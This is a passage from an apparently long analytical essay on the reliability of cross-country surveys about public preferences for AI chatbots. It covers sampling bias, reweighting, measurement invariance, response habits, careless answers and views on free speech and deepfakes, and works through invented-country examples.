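| PRISM, France | 14 | 26 |
| Global Dialogues, one round | 15 to 21 on average | 21 to 25 |
| OpenAI, outside the US | Under 40 on average | Over 15 |
| PRISM, South Africa | 91 | 10 |
| Meta's 2023 forum | 336 to 414 | 5 |
| World Values Survey | About 1,400 on average | 2.6 |
| Free-speech survey | Nearly 1,600 on average | 2.5 |
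| Community Alignment survey | 3,000 | 1.8 |

These margins cover only chance error from random sampling. If a survey reaches people who don't represent the public, a larger sample narrows the margin but doesn't correct the error.

### How the same mistake can hide a gap or create one

Recruiting similar people in each country can hide a real difference between the countries. Suppose researchers ask people in the invented countries of Aland and Boria whether a chatbot should refuse to joke about religion.

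| | Aland | Boria |
|---|---|---|
| English readers who want it to refuse | 30% | 30% |
| Other people who want it to refuse | 40% | 80% |
| English readers as a share of the public | 50% | 10% |
| Whole public | 35% | 75% |

A survey of people who read English would find 30 percent in both countries and report agreement, although the two publics are 40 points apart. PRISM and OpenAI's survey could both have this error because they required English.

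Recruiting different kinds of people in each country can make two publics appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that 20 percent of people in both Aland and Boria are graduates, and that in each country 30 percent of graduates and 60 percent of everyone else want the chatbot to refuse. Overall, 54 percent of each public wants it to refuse. If interviewers visit homes in Aland, they will find about 54 percent. If Boria's sample comes from an online panel in which 90 percent are graduates, the result there will be 33 percent, which creates a false gap of 21 points.

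The samples in Meta's forum differed in age and education. The average Brazilian participant was 39 and the average German was 52. About 68 percent of the Americans had some higher education, compared with 23 percent of the Brazilians. Some of these gaps reflect real differences between the populations, and the researchers used weights to correct for the rest.

### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. Suppose 40 percent of Borians live in cities and 60 percent in the countryside, but a sample of 100 has 80 city dwellers and 20 rural people. Twenty of the city dwellers (25 percent) and 15 of the rural people (75 percent) want the chatbot to refuse, so the raw result is 35 percent in favor of refusal.

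Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 for city dwellers and 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 for rural people. The corrected result is (20 × 0.5 + 15 × 3) ÷ 100, or 55 percent.

The correction makes the result less precise, because 20 people's answers now carry most of the weight. Hadfield and Konya measure this loss with a standard formula, which squares each group's population share, divides by its sample share and adds up the results. Here that gives 0.16 ÷ 0.8 + 0.36 ÷ 0.2 = 2, so the 100 answers are only as precise as 50 unweighted ones. For the Global Dialogues, they found that weighting a round of about 1,000 people by country, gender and age made it as precise as about 189 unweighted answers, which raises the margin of error on a worldwide figure from 3 points to about 7. Weighting by country and urban or rural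 residence made it as precise as about 96, which raises the margin to about 10 points.

Weighting can't supply the opinions of people missing from the sample. Every rural Borian in the example answered online. Suppose two-thirds of rural Borians are offline, and 90 percent of them want the chatbot to refuse. The true rural figure is then 85 percent rather than 75, and the national figure is 61 percent rather than 55. Counting each online rural Borian three times doesn't correct the error, because those who are offline have different views. If no rural people had answered, there would be no rural answers to weight.

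### Online and face-to-face samples compared

Boas, Christenson and Glick (2018) tested this view directly on political opinions in *Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,000 people in each country from each of three sources: Facebook advertisements, Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, and a panel from the survey company Qualtrics. They compared the answers with those from face-to-face surveys of random samples, including the World Values Survey. The online questionnaire was in English in both countries.

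The Indian participants were disproportionately young, male, wealthy and upper-caste. They averaged a university-level education, while those surveyed face to face averaged about eight years of school. The table compares some of the Indian results, including support for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that won the 2014 election.

| India | Face to face | Facebook | Mechanical Turk | Qualtrics | Online, after weighting |
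|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the BJP in 2014 | 32% | 63% | 61% | 74% | 63% to 73% |
| Left (1) to right (10), average | 4.97 | 5.69 | 6.38 | 6.44 | 5.72 to 6.56 |
| Interest in politics (1 to 4), average | 2.65 | 2.97 | 3.19 | 3.22 | 2.98 to 3.23 |
| Lower caste | 70% | 24% | 56% | 43% | 16% to 30% |

Boas and colleagues weighted their samples by age, sex and region. This barely changed the political results and made the caste imbalance worse. YouGov matched its samples on the same three characteristics in every country for the earlier free-speech survey. Weighting by education might have helped more, but the online samples included few poorly educated Indians to give extra weight to.

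The American samples were much closer to the public. Among voters on the Qualtrics panel, 57 percent had chosen Barack Obama in 2012, compared with 58 percent in the face-to-face survey. The same recruitment method can work well in one country and badly in another, and can even reverse a comparison between them. In the face-to-face surveys, Americans were almost exactly in the middle of a liberal-conservative scale and Indians were slightly left of the middle of theirs. On Mechanical Turk, Americans were on the liberal side and Indians were on the right. The two scales differ, so the size of the gap means little.

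Internet use in India has grown since 2015, so online samples there may be better now. The comparison also covered politics rather than AI.

For Nigeria and Kenya, the best comparison covers who takes part in surveys, not what they think. *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?* (Collins, Contreras and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 samples from nine low- and middle-income countries with official household surveys. Most samples recruited by phone or online had too many men, young people, city dwellers and educated people. Samples recruited through social media were large but tended to be far from national averages. The Nigerian one had 173,332 responses, compared with 1,599 in Afrobarometer's face-to-face survey there. Weighting did not bring most averages substantially closer to the official figures.

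The interview method can affect answers even when the people interviewed are similar. In an experiment in rural Nigeria, *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*, by Markhof, Wollburg and colleagues, found consistent differences between phone and in-person answers on subjects such as health and work. This complicates comparisons between countries surveyed by different methods. The United Nations Development Programme's survey on AI relied mainly on phone calls but used web questionnaires in Germany and the United States, according to its *2025 AI Survey Methodology* (2025). Pew Research Center combined phone, face-to-face and online interviews in its spring 2024 global survey.

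### Which claims hold up

Claims of worldwide agreement are safest when the majority is very large. Suppose a third of the world's adults could not have joined the Global Dialogues, and the participants perfectly represent the rest. The share of adults worldwide who agree would be lowest if none of the missing third agreed, and highest if all of them did.

| Finding from the Global Dialogues | Participants | Possible worldwide range |
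|---|---|---|
| Fear that children will become emotionally dependent on AI | 87.4% | 58% to 92% |
| Support for actively discouraging attachment | 73.1% | 49% to 82% |
| AI companions are acceptable for lonely people | 54% | 36% to 69% |

The fear about children would be a majority view even in the worst case, but the acceptance of companions might not be. The real uncertainty is greater, since people who take paid surveys probably differ from other internet users. Among participants, 67 percent said they use AI for emotional support at least monthly, which people without internet access can't do.

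PRISM's finding that truthfulness is the most common request holds up for English speakers who do online work. People with graduate degrees asked for it more often, but they were only 16 percent of participants, so oversampling them can't explain its lead. The evidence for regional differences is much weaker. PRISM had about 50 people from the Nordic countries, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's findings about Latin Americans mostly describe Mexicans and Chileans. OpenAI's survey can't support claims about any single country except perhaps the United States, where about a third of its participants lived.

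In Meta's forum, the 33-point gap between Brazilians and Germans over the use of people's online activity is far too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. The gap also remained after weighting by age, gender and education. The shared dislike of covert chatbot behavior is more credible because it appeared in samples with quite different ages and education levels. But all four groups were volunteers with an interest in AI, so people without that interest might have different priorities.

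The Community Alignment survey provides stronger evidence that France, Italy and the United States are similar to one another than that any of them is similar to India. The samples were large and matched on education, but about half of the Indian participants preferred to read in English, which most Indians can't do comfortably. The survey may therefore have compared the French public with a fairly cosmopolitan part of the Indian one.

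Much of the evidence that countries differ on religion and sexuality comes from interviews in people's homes, while most of the evidence that countries want similar things from AI comes from people who volunteered online. The contrast may be partly due to the samples as well as the subject. Researchers could test this by asking an online panel how important God is in their lives. If French and Brazilian panelists differed as much as the French and Brazilians in the World Values Survey do, the online sample would not have hidden the difference, and the evidence of similar preferences about AI would be more convincing. A more expensive test would be to add a few questions about chatbots to the World Values Survey.

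## Translation and answering habits as sources of apparent difference

Two publics can hold the same views and still give different answers, even if researchers survey every adult in both countries. Suppose a survey asks how strongly people agree that a chatbot should avoid hurting religious feelings, and the translation into one language uses a verb closer to "respect". Hardly anyone opposes respect, so that version is easier to agree with, and the public that answers it will seem more protective of religion.

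People also have habits in how they answer surveys. Some agree with almost any statement, and some never choose the ends of a scale. If a habit is more common in one country than in another, the resulting gap in answers can look like a difference of opinion.

### How an attitude becomes an answer

Survey researchers describe the problem with an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

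The attitude is what the researcher wants to measure but can't observe directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero, so a question that is easy to agree with has a high intercept. The error covers accidents, such as a misread word, which mostly cancel out in a large sample.

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing, with the same loading and intercept, in every group. Suppose people in the invented countries of Aland and Boria have the same average attitude, 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but Boria's translator used a softer verb. The two countries' average answers could then differ even though their average attitudes are the same.

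| | Intercept | Loading × attitude | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aland | 2 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 5 |
| Boria | 4 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 7 |

Borians appear to be two points more protective of religion, although the two publics feel the same. A larger sample wouldn't remove this gap, because the softer verb in the translation affects every Borian's answer.

Comparing changes is safer. Suppose a deliberative poll raises the average attitude by 2 points in both countries. The average answer then rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in each, because each country's intercept stays the same and cancels out. But if the loading in Boria were only 0.3, Borians' answers would rise by only 0.6 points, and Borians would seem half as open to persuasion as Alanders.

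### Three levels of comparability

To test for invariance, researchers need several questions about the same attitude. They check three conditions in order, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions group together | Whether the attitude has a similar structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Changes, and links between attitudes |
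| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages |

Surveys about AI often ask just one question on a subject, and with only one question, researchers can't tell a high intercept from a strong attitude. Even with several questions, the test can miss a problem that affects all of them. If Borians score higher than Alanders on one of four questions about religion and the same on the other three, the odd question probably has a different intercept. But if Borians score higher on all four because they tend to agree with everything, the result will look like a real difference in attitude.

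*Comparability of Formative Measures* (Sokolov, 2021) gives an example from the World Values Survey, with about 90,000 respondents in 60 countries. Questions about liberal ideas of democracy grouped together in the same way across countries and shared some of their loadings, but they failed the third level because their intercepts differed. Questions about authoritarian ideas of democracy failed even the first level. Using a newer statistical method, Sokolov could still estimate national averages on the liberal questions quite precisely, so failing the third level doesn't always rule out a comparison.

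### One word, several wishes

Even with a perfect translation, people may agree on a word but want different things. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops held in 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Participants tried generative AI, then discussed in small groups what it should contribute to education, public services or the arts. Researchers from each country sorted the groups' notes into themes, then agreed on a common list.

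The groups agreed most on accessibility, which three of the five Nigerian groups, three of the four Japanese groups and all five German groups considered necessary for AI to benefit society. But in Japan and Germany, the main concern was whether people would have the skills to use AI. In Nigeria, the main concerns also included the price of the tools, poor internet connections and the cost of bringing AI into schools. A company could address the Japanese concern with built-in lessons, but many Nigerians would first need a cheap version that works on a slow connection.

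Something similar happened with regulation. During the discussions, the Japanese groups asked for guidelines, while the German groups leaned toward binding law. In a questionnaire afterward, however, 73 percent of the Japanese participants and 68 percent of the German participants wanted a mix of binding and voluntary rules.

The workshops were too small to establish what any of the three publics wants, and all the Nigerian groups had chosen to discuss education. The researchers also chose the label "accessibility" themselves, so some of the agreement comes from how they sorted the notes. But they could still see from the notes what each group meant. A survey that asked whether AI should be accessible would probably have found large majorities in all three countries and missed the difference.

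### The dispute over the values map

The Inglehart-Welzel map of national values also depends on measurement invariance, because it compares national averages. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the map's two axes and a revised pair of scales by the political scientist Christian Welzel. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, the scales lacked the first two levels of invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A low score for self-expression in Jordan may therefore mean something different from a low score in Sweden.

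Other researchers had similar problems comparing values across countries. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) describes an earlier attempt to test self-expression values in which the countries differed so much that the statistical models never reached a solution. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) reports that one of Welzel's revised scales mixed different kinds of values and was not comparable across countries or cultural zones.

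Welzel and his colleagues have two main replies. The first is that researchers should judge a scale by what it predicts. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) argue that a scale's national averages can correlate strongly with other facts about countries even when individuals' answers to its questions don't correlate with each other at all. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a response to Rudnev, Welzel (2016) complains that scholars often reject such scales as invalid despite these national correlations.

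The second reply is that simple arithmetic can make a scale fail the tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published in 2021) that this happens when national averages differ on questions with a fixed range of answers. For example, suppose half of Alanders accept divorce and the same half accept homosexuality, so the correlation between the two answers is 1. In Boria, half accept divorce but only 5 percent accept homosexuality. Even if all of that 5 percent also accept divorce, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.23. The two questions look closely related in Aland and barely related in Boria, although both publics understand them in the same way.

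Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One concerns what a scale is. People's answers should correlate if a single attitude causes them, but they needn't if the score is just a sum of separate things, as wealth is a sum of savings and property. Welzel and colleagues treat values scores as sums of this kind, and Meuleman and colleagues respond that they haven't justified doing so. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues maintain that they have a mathematical proof of the arithmetic problem.

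The arithmetic argument is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people understood the questions differently, but it doesn't show that they understood them the same way. The argument from prediction supports large gaps between countries better than small ones. If Sweden and Ethiopia are far apart, a small shift from translation won't change their order, and the averages will still predict other national facts. The same shift could reverse the order of two countries that are close together.

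Zhang and colleagues used people's choices of chatbot replies to place individuals on the map's axes. Prediction at the national level also does little to justify these individual scores, which would need support from repeat measurements of the same people.

Wightman and colleagues cite two studies that found stronger evidence of equal loadings for the short version of Schwartz's scale of personal values in the European Social Survey (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008; Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011). Equal loadings allow researchers to compare, for example, how closely religion is linked to conformity in Poland and in Spain. To compare average levels of conformity, they would also need equal intercepts. Success among European countries is weak evidence that the scale would work as well in Nigeria or India.

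### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on the question's content. People with a habit of agreeing will agree more strongly with every agree-disagree statement than others who hold the same views. A habit of choosing extreme options widens the spread of answers. If Borians say 10 or 0 where Alanders with the same views say 7 or 3, Boria will look polarized and Aland moderate.

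Averaging results over many questions can give a rough idea of how much a habit of agreeing might matter. Across 25 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum, support after deliberation averaged 59 percent among Brazilians and 53 percent among Germans. If this six-point difference came entirely from Brazilians agreeing more readily, removing it would reduce the gap over the use of people's online activity from 33 points to 27. It would also widen the gap over relying on globally recognized authorities, which more Germans supported, from 7 points to 13. So this habit probably doesn't explain the largest disagreement, though it could account for some of the smaller ones. Brazilians may also have liked more of the proposals.

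People tend to judge themselves against their neighbors, which can hide real differences between countries. The psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002. Suppose the average Alander's true concern for religious feelings is 3 and the average Borian's is 7. If people give a 5 when they are about as concerned as their neighbors, both countries will average 5, and the four-point gap will disappear. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out this effect in their own data, but surveys about AI rarely test for it.

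### Remedies

Good translation is the most direct way to keep intercepts equal. In team translation, two or more translators work independently, then meet with a survey specialist to reconcile their versions, and finally test the questions on native speakers. The meeting helps because a single translator may not notice that people agree more readily with "respect" than with "avoid hurting".

When a habit affects every rating a person gives, researchers can correct for it by subtracting the person's average rating from each one. Someone who averages 8 across all questions and rates accuracy 9 and politeness 7 gets adjusted ratings of +1 and −1. This works well for comparing priorities, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

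Forced choice avoids the problem because people choosing among four replies to a prompt can't agree with all of them and have no scale on which to pick extreme points. But they can still click carelessly or favor the first reply, and the translator has to preserve the differences among the four.

Anchoring vignettes can reveal when respondents use different standards. Researchers describe the same imaginary chatbot to everyone, such as one that asks who will be present before it tells a joke about a priest. They ask respondents how careful this chatbot is about religion, and then how careful they want their own chatbot to be.

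| | Rating of the imaginary chatbot | How careful their own should be |
|---|---|---|
| Aland | 7 | 7 |
| Boria | 5 | 7 |

Both publics ask for a 7, but Alanders want a chatbot like the one described and Borians want a more careful one. The method assumes that everyone pictures the same chatbot and that each person uses the same standard for both questions.

Researchers can also measure the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual people to take a survey in one of their two languages. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the language. The cause could be a translation error, or the language itself may bring different norms to mind.

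### Why fewer Indians chose the ordinary reply

The Community Alignment survey used forced choice, but it still found a large gap between the United States and India. Participants chose between a Meta model's ordinary reply and three others written to express particular values. They chose the ordinary reply 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India. The gap is hard to interpret because inattention, translation and values could each have contributed.

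People who choose at random among four replies pick the ordinary one 25 percent of the time. Suppose Americans all paid attention, and attentive Indians had the same preferences as Americans. If r is the share of Indian choices that were random, then:

61 × (1 − r) + 25 × r = 35

This gives r = 26 ÷ 36, or about 72 percent. By the same calculation, 44 percent of choices in Brazil, 28 percent in France and 22 percent in Italy would have to be random. If some Americans also chose at random, all of these figures would be higher.

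The next table shows how often attentive Indians would have chosen the ordinary reply if fewer choices were random.

| Random choices in India | Ordinary reply among attentive Indians | Remaining gap with the US, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 26 |
| 10% | 36% | 25 |
| 30% | 39% | 22 |
| 50% | 45% | 16 |
| 72% | 61% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe attention tests for their separate Community Alignment dataset, but not for this survey. In those tests, only one of the replies was related to the prompt. The team removed more than 350 people from that project for failing several quality checks, compared with 3,603 who contributed to the dataset. This suggests the rate of carelessness was high enough to matter but far below 72 percent. However, the dataset's contributors were hired and paid by the hour, so they may have been more careful than survey panelists.

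Repeating a prompt would be a simple test of attention. If attentive people always made the same choice twice and 72 percent of people chose at random, the two choices would match only 46 percent of the time (28 percent, plus a quarter of 72 percent). Researchers should also vary the order of the replies, because someone who always clicks the first one would otherwise give matching answers without reading anything.

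Translation might explain the gap if the ordinary reply was better written than the others in English but lost that advantage in other languages. The United States was the only country where everyone read the original English, but about half of the Indian participants read it too. If they had chosen the ordinary reply as often as Americans did, Hindi readers would have to have chosen it only 9 percent of the time to produce India's average of 35 percent. Random choice would give 25 percent, so the Hindi version would have to have put people off that reply in particular. If poor translation instead made Hindi readers choose at random, the Indians who read English would have chosen the ordinary reply 45 percent of the time, still 16 points less than Americans.

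Values are a plausible part of the explanation, because the ordinary replies leaned heavily toward self-expression and Indians may have rejected them for that reason. But when people chose one of the other three replies, the distribution of values was similar in every country. That seems to count against this explanation, though leaving out the ordinary replies could have hidden a difference.

For example, suppose the ordinary reply always expressed self-expression values, and people who rejected it split evenly among the other three replies. The average score would be 0.5 in both countries without the ordinary reply, but about 0.81 in the United States and 0.68 in India if that reply were included and counted as 1.

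People may also have liked the ordinary reply for reasons unrelated to values. When the prompt asked for help with a wedding speech, the ordinary reply suggested listing memories of the couple and organizing the speech into a beginning, middle and end. The other three mainly advised the user on whether to emphasize the community, the couple or a personal point of view. An American might choose the ordinary reply because it is practical, while an Indian might choose another because they believe a wedding speech should honor the families, or because they find the ordinary advice too generic.

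At least part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in what the participants preferred, since neither carelessness nor Hindi translation is likely to explain all of it. But the survey can't show whether that difference concerns values, style or usefulness, so it is poor evidence that Indians want a more traditional chatbot.

Comparing Hindi and English readers would help show whether translation affected the result, but Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for India. If both groups chose the ordinary reply about 35 percent of the time, poor Hindi translation would be an unlikely cause. If English readers chose it much more often, the cause could be the translation or differences between the two groups. Participants chose which language to use, and Indians who prefer English are more likely to be educated and live in cities, so they might have preferred different replies from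 Hindi readers in any language.

To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign Indians who read both Hindi and English well to one language or the other. If those given English chose the ordinary reply 45 percent of the time and those given Hindi chose it 35 percent, language would account for 10 points among bilingual Indians. The effect might differ for people who read only Hindi, whom this kind of experiment cannot include.

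## Criticism of governments and national leaders

Fear can change people's answers too, especially when a survey asks about the people who run their country. This makes it hard to tell whether publics under different kinds of government want AI to defer to those in power. People could also want quite different things. Suppose a president ends an irrigation subsidy, and a farmer is angry about it. The farmer might want:

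1. people to be free to criticize the president
2. a chatbot to help when asked, by drafting a letter to a newspaper or answering questions about the president's record
3. a chatbot to offer criticism unasked, such as by adding that many economists consider the policy a failure when the farmer only wanted to know the date of the last payment

The farmer could easily want the first two but not the third, because he may not want a foreign company's product to volunteer opinions about his president. He could also want only the first, if he thinks people should write their own letters to newspapers. Nearly all the evidence is about the first wish.

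### Freedom for people to criticize

The main source is the 2024 survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech. Respondents answered questions about particular kinds of statement, such as criticism of the government. In three other questions, they rated how important it is that people can speak, the media can report and everyone can use the internet without government censorship. In two more, they weighed free speech against national security and economic stability. An index combines answers to eight questions into a score out of 100.

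The survey's questions about statements ask people to choose whether anyone should be able to say such things publicly or the government should be able to prevent them "in some circumstances", according to *Who Cares about Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2021), a report on the first round. Someone who would only stop criticism that reveals troop movements has to choose the second option, so the question may understate support for allowing ordinary criticism.

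Median support across countries for allowing criticism of the government was 90 percent in 2024, according to The Wire's *India Ranks 24th Among 33 Countries in Index* (2025). Reason's *Survey* reports that in the United States, 89 percent of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters would allow it. Support was below 75 percent in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and the four African countries surveyed. PWOnlyIAS's *Global Free Speech Index*, a summary for Indian exam candidates, puts the share of Indians who would let the government restrict such criticism at 37 percent, the highest in the survey. If that figure is right, no country surveyed had a majority for restrictions.

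The full index varies more, from 54 in Jordan to 88 in Norway. It tends to be higher where people have more freedom of expression in practice. In the 2021 round, Skaaning and Krishnarajan compared the index with expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. They found a correlation of 0.55, which means the ratings account for about 30 percent of the variation in the index. People may learn to value a freedom they already have, or their support for it may help preserve it. People in repressive countries may also hide how much they want it.

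Hungary, Venezuela and India stood out in 2024 because their publics wanted much more freedom of speech than they had. Hungary scored 85.5 and Venezuela 81.8, both above the United States. Mchangama, the think tank's director, told Latham that a fairly significant part of both populations may be unhappy with how their governments treat free speech. India ranked only 24th, with a score of 62.6, but experts rated its actual freedom low even for a country with that score, though Indians themselves tended to think free speech in their country had improved.

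Pew Research Center's figures on free expression come from phone and face-to-face interviews in most countries, so they help check the results from the online samples. *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in 35 countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. Across these countries, a median of 59 percent considered free speech very important, but a median of only 31 percent thought people in their country were completely free to say what they want. In 31 of the 35 countries, the share who considered free speech very important was larger than the share who thought people were completely free to speak. For a free press, the medians were 61 and 28 percent.

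Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of people in Singapore considered free speech very important and 11 percent felt completely free to speak. In India, 47 percent considered it very important and 50 percent felt completely free. This supports the online survey's finding that Indians value free speech less than most publics do and feel better about how much they have.

### What people would let AI produce

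Support for free speech falls when AI generates the content. Mchangama writes for FIRE that less than half the public in every country surveyed accepted AI-generated content that insults the national flag. Part of the reason is that many people object to flag insults from anyone. In 20 of the 33 countries surveyed in 2021, including France, Israel and Brazil, fewer than half would allow people to insult the flag. But Mchangama told Latham that most Americans would let a person insult the flag, while far fewer would let AI generate the insult.

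Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, had the least support. At most 38 percent of people in any country accepted deepfakes of politicians, and Reason reports an American figure of 21.5 percent. The AI questions that Latham describes cover deepfakes, the flag, religion and minorities, but not whether AI may criticize a government.

The deepfake question is a poor substitute for one about criticism. Someone might want a chatbot to list the prime minister's broken promises and still object to a fake video of him taking a bribe. The table compares the five countries that The Wire lists as most tolerant of deepfakes of politicians with five of the least tolerant. The index scores are from The Future of Free Speech's *Global Survey 2025* (2025), and the last column is from Pew.

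| Country | View of deepfakes of politicians | Free speech index, 2024 | Would let people criticize the government, 2021 | Free speech is very important, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Most tolerant | 85.5 | 93% | 70% |
| South Korea | Most tolerant | 77.8 | 85% | 59% |
| Taiwan | Most tolerant | 73.4 | 90% | Not surveyed |
| India | Most tolerant | 62.6 | 67% | 47% |
| Indonesia | Most tolerant | 56.8 | 83% | 44% |
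| Venezuela | Least tolerant | 81.8 | 96% | Not surveyed |
| Chile | Least tolerant | 81.3 | Not surveyed | 78% |
| United Kingdom | Least tolerant | 80.9 | 96% | 66% |
| France | Least tolerant | 74.9 | 92% | 75% |
| Germany | Least tolerant | 74.8 | 94% | 87% |

Support for free speech is high in all the countries in the lower half, but ranges from very high to very low in the upper half. Venezuelans and Germans are among the people least willing to restrict criticism, which suggests that their opposition to deepfakes doesn't come from a wish to protect leaders. They may object to deepfakes because they value honest criticism and think forgeries discredit it, since voters who have seen a fake video of a bribe may not believe a real one.

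Most people want someone to control what AI can generate. In every country surveyed except Taiwan, the most popular option was for governments and technology companies to regulate it together. People who want a law against deepfakes aren't necessarily deferring to those in power. They may expect the law to leave criticism alone, and may also worry that it won't. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 41 percent of respondents thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech in politics. Yet 69 percent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

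### Why India looks permissive about AI

India ranks low on support for free speech in general but high on tolerance of deepfakes. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports a similar reversal for AI content as a whole, with India and Pakistan among the most permissive countries and Japan and France among the least. In *Between index and illusion* (Baloch, 2025), however, a Pakistani digital rights advocate interprets the same survey as showing that Pakistanis have little tolerance for AI content that targets religion, minorities or national symbols. Both accounts can be right, because no country had a majority in favor of allowing these kinds of content, so Pakistan could rank near the top even if most Pakistanis were opposed.

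One possible reason for the reversal is enthusiasm for AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys, finds that people in India and China are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Someone who expects AI to improve her life may dislike any limit on it, regardless of her views on insults to the flag. Newsreel Asia's *Where Does India Stand in Free Speech Ranking?* (2025) reports that a significant share of people in India, Pakistan and Venezuela wanted no regulation of generative AI.

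Venezuela doesn't fit this explanation well, since its public was also among the least tolerant of deepfakes. Using AI doesn't guarantee tolerance either. Over 80 percent of American adults said they had used products containing AI, but only about a fifth accepted deepfakes of politicians.

Careless answers could also produce the reversal, because random choices between two options pull every result toward 50 percent. Suppose that attentive people in every country give the same answers, with 90 percent in favor of allowing criticism of the government and 20 percent in favor of allowing deepfakes. If 30 percent of participants in one country answer at random, the results there will be:

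criticism: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 percent

deepfakes: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 percent

That country would seem to care less about free speech and be more relaxed about AI, even though its attentive participants agree with attentive participants elsewhere. A tendency to agree with survey questions could have a similar effect if the AI questions were yes-or-no, because the speech questions made people choose between two stated positions.

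Careless answers can't explain all of India's results. If 37 percent of Indians would restrict criticism, at most 63 percent would allow it. To bring support for allowing criticism down from 90 percent to 63, about two-thirds of Indian participants would have to answer at random. Support for deepfakes would then be about 40 percent, which is higher than the survey found anywhere. Pew's interviews in India also found that a smaller share of people than in most countries considered free speech very important.

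Real tolerance is the simplest explanation for Hungary, which ranks high on both free speech and deepfakes. It explains India less well, because Indians would have to be more tolerant of AI than of other people. Researchers could check by comparing each person's answers to the two questions about the flag. If many Indians would let AI insult the flag but not a person, enthusiasm for AI or careless answers would be more likely explanations than tolerance.

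### When people hide their views

Support for allowing criticism of the government was relatively low in Turkey, Egypt, Malaysia and India. Skaaning and Krishnarajan raise the possibility of preference falsification there, which means that people state a view they do not hold because their true view is risky or frowned on. Some people in these countries may want their government to limit criticism, while others may not want this but be afraid to tell a stranger.

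A list experiment lets people report a risky view without revealing that they personally hold it. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy football", and each person says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three plus "I support the president". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second averages 2.2, the extra statement must be true of about 60 percent of people. If 80 percent say they support the president when asked directly, about 20 percent are probably hiding their opinion.

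This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 3 or 4 points for a direct question to 500 people. The method also does not protect someone to whom all four statements apply, because answering "four" reveals that they all do.

Results from Russia and China differ considerably. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments in early 2015 to estimate that about 80 percent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin. That was within 10 points of the figure from direct questions, so most of the support seemed sincere. In an online survey in China, Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found that support for the government was about 25 points lower on each of four common measures when people could answer indirectly.

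The method can produce part of a gap like this. When Frye and colleagues repeated their work in Russia between 2020 and 2022, the indirect estimates were 10 to 20 points below the direct ones. But lists with an extra statement that nobody had reason to lie about also gave estimates that were too low, perhaps because people count less carefully when a list is longer. The researchers concluded that Putin might still be about as popular as polls suggested.

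People may also exaggerate how much they value free speech. Skaaning and Krishnarajan report that two list experiments in the 2021 free-speech survey showed people in many countries overstating how important they considered the right to criticize their government. Fear of the government would have the opposite effect, but people in a country that takes pride in its freedoms may be embarrassed to say that the government should silence its critics. The true median could therefore be below 90 percent, and the gap between Germany and India could be smaller than it looks if Germans exaggerate their support and Indians conceal theirs.

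The same problem would affect a survey about AI in a repressive country. People who want a chatbot to answer questions honestly about the president may be afraid to say so. In a list experiment, one group could see a list of three harmless things a chatbot might do, such as suggest recipes, and another group could see the same list plus "tell people about accusations against the president". Each person would say how many of the things on their list a chatbot should do. To distinguish the farmer's second and third wishes, researchers would need a third group, whose list included mentioning the accusations when nobody has asked.

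Comparing answers to two similar questions within one country is safer than comparing countries, because fear should affect both answers in roughly the same way. If 70 percent of people in a repressive country say they would let a neighbor criticize the president and 40 percent say they would let a chatbot help him do it, both figures may be too low, but the gap probably reflects a real difference in how people view the neighbor's criticism and the chatbot's help.

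### What governments require

Some governments decide what chatbots may say about them without asking the public. China requires AI systems to conform to "socialist core values", censorship norms and national security priorities, according to Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They rated how well six jurisdictions protect free speech in generative AI. The United States ranked first with 93.8 percent, India fifth with 58.5 percent and China last with 12 percent.

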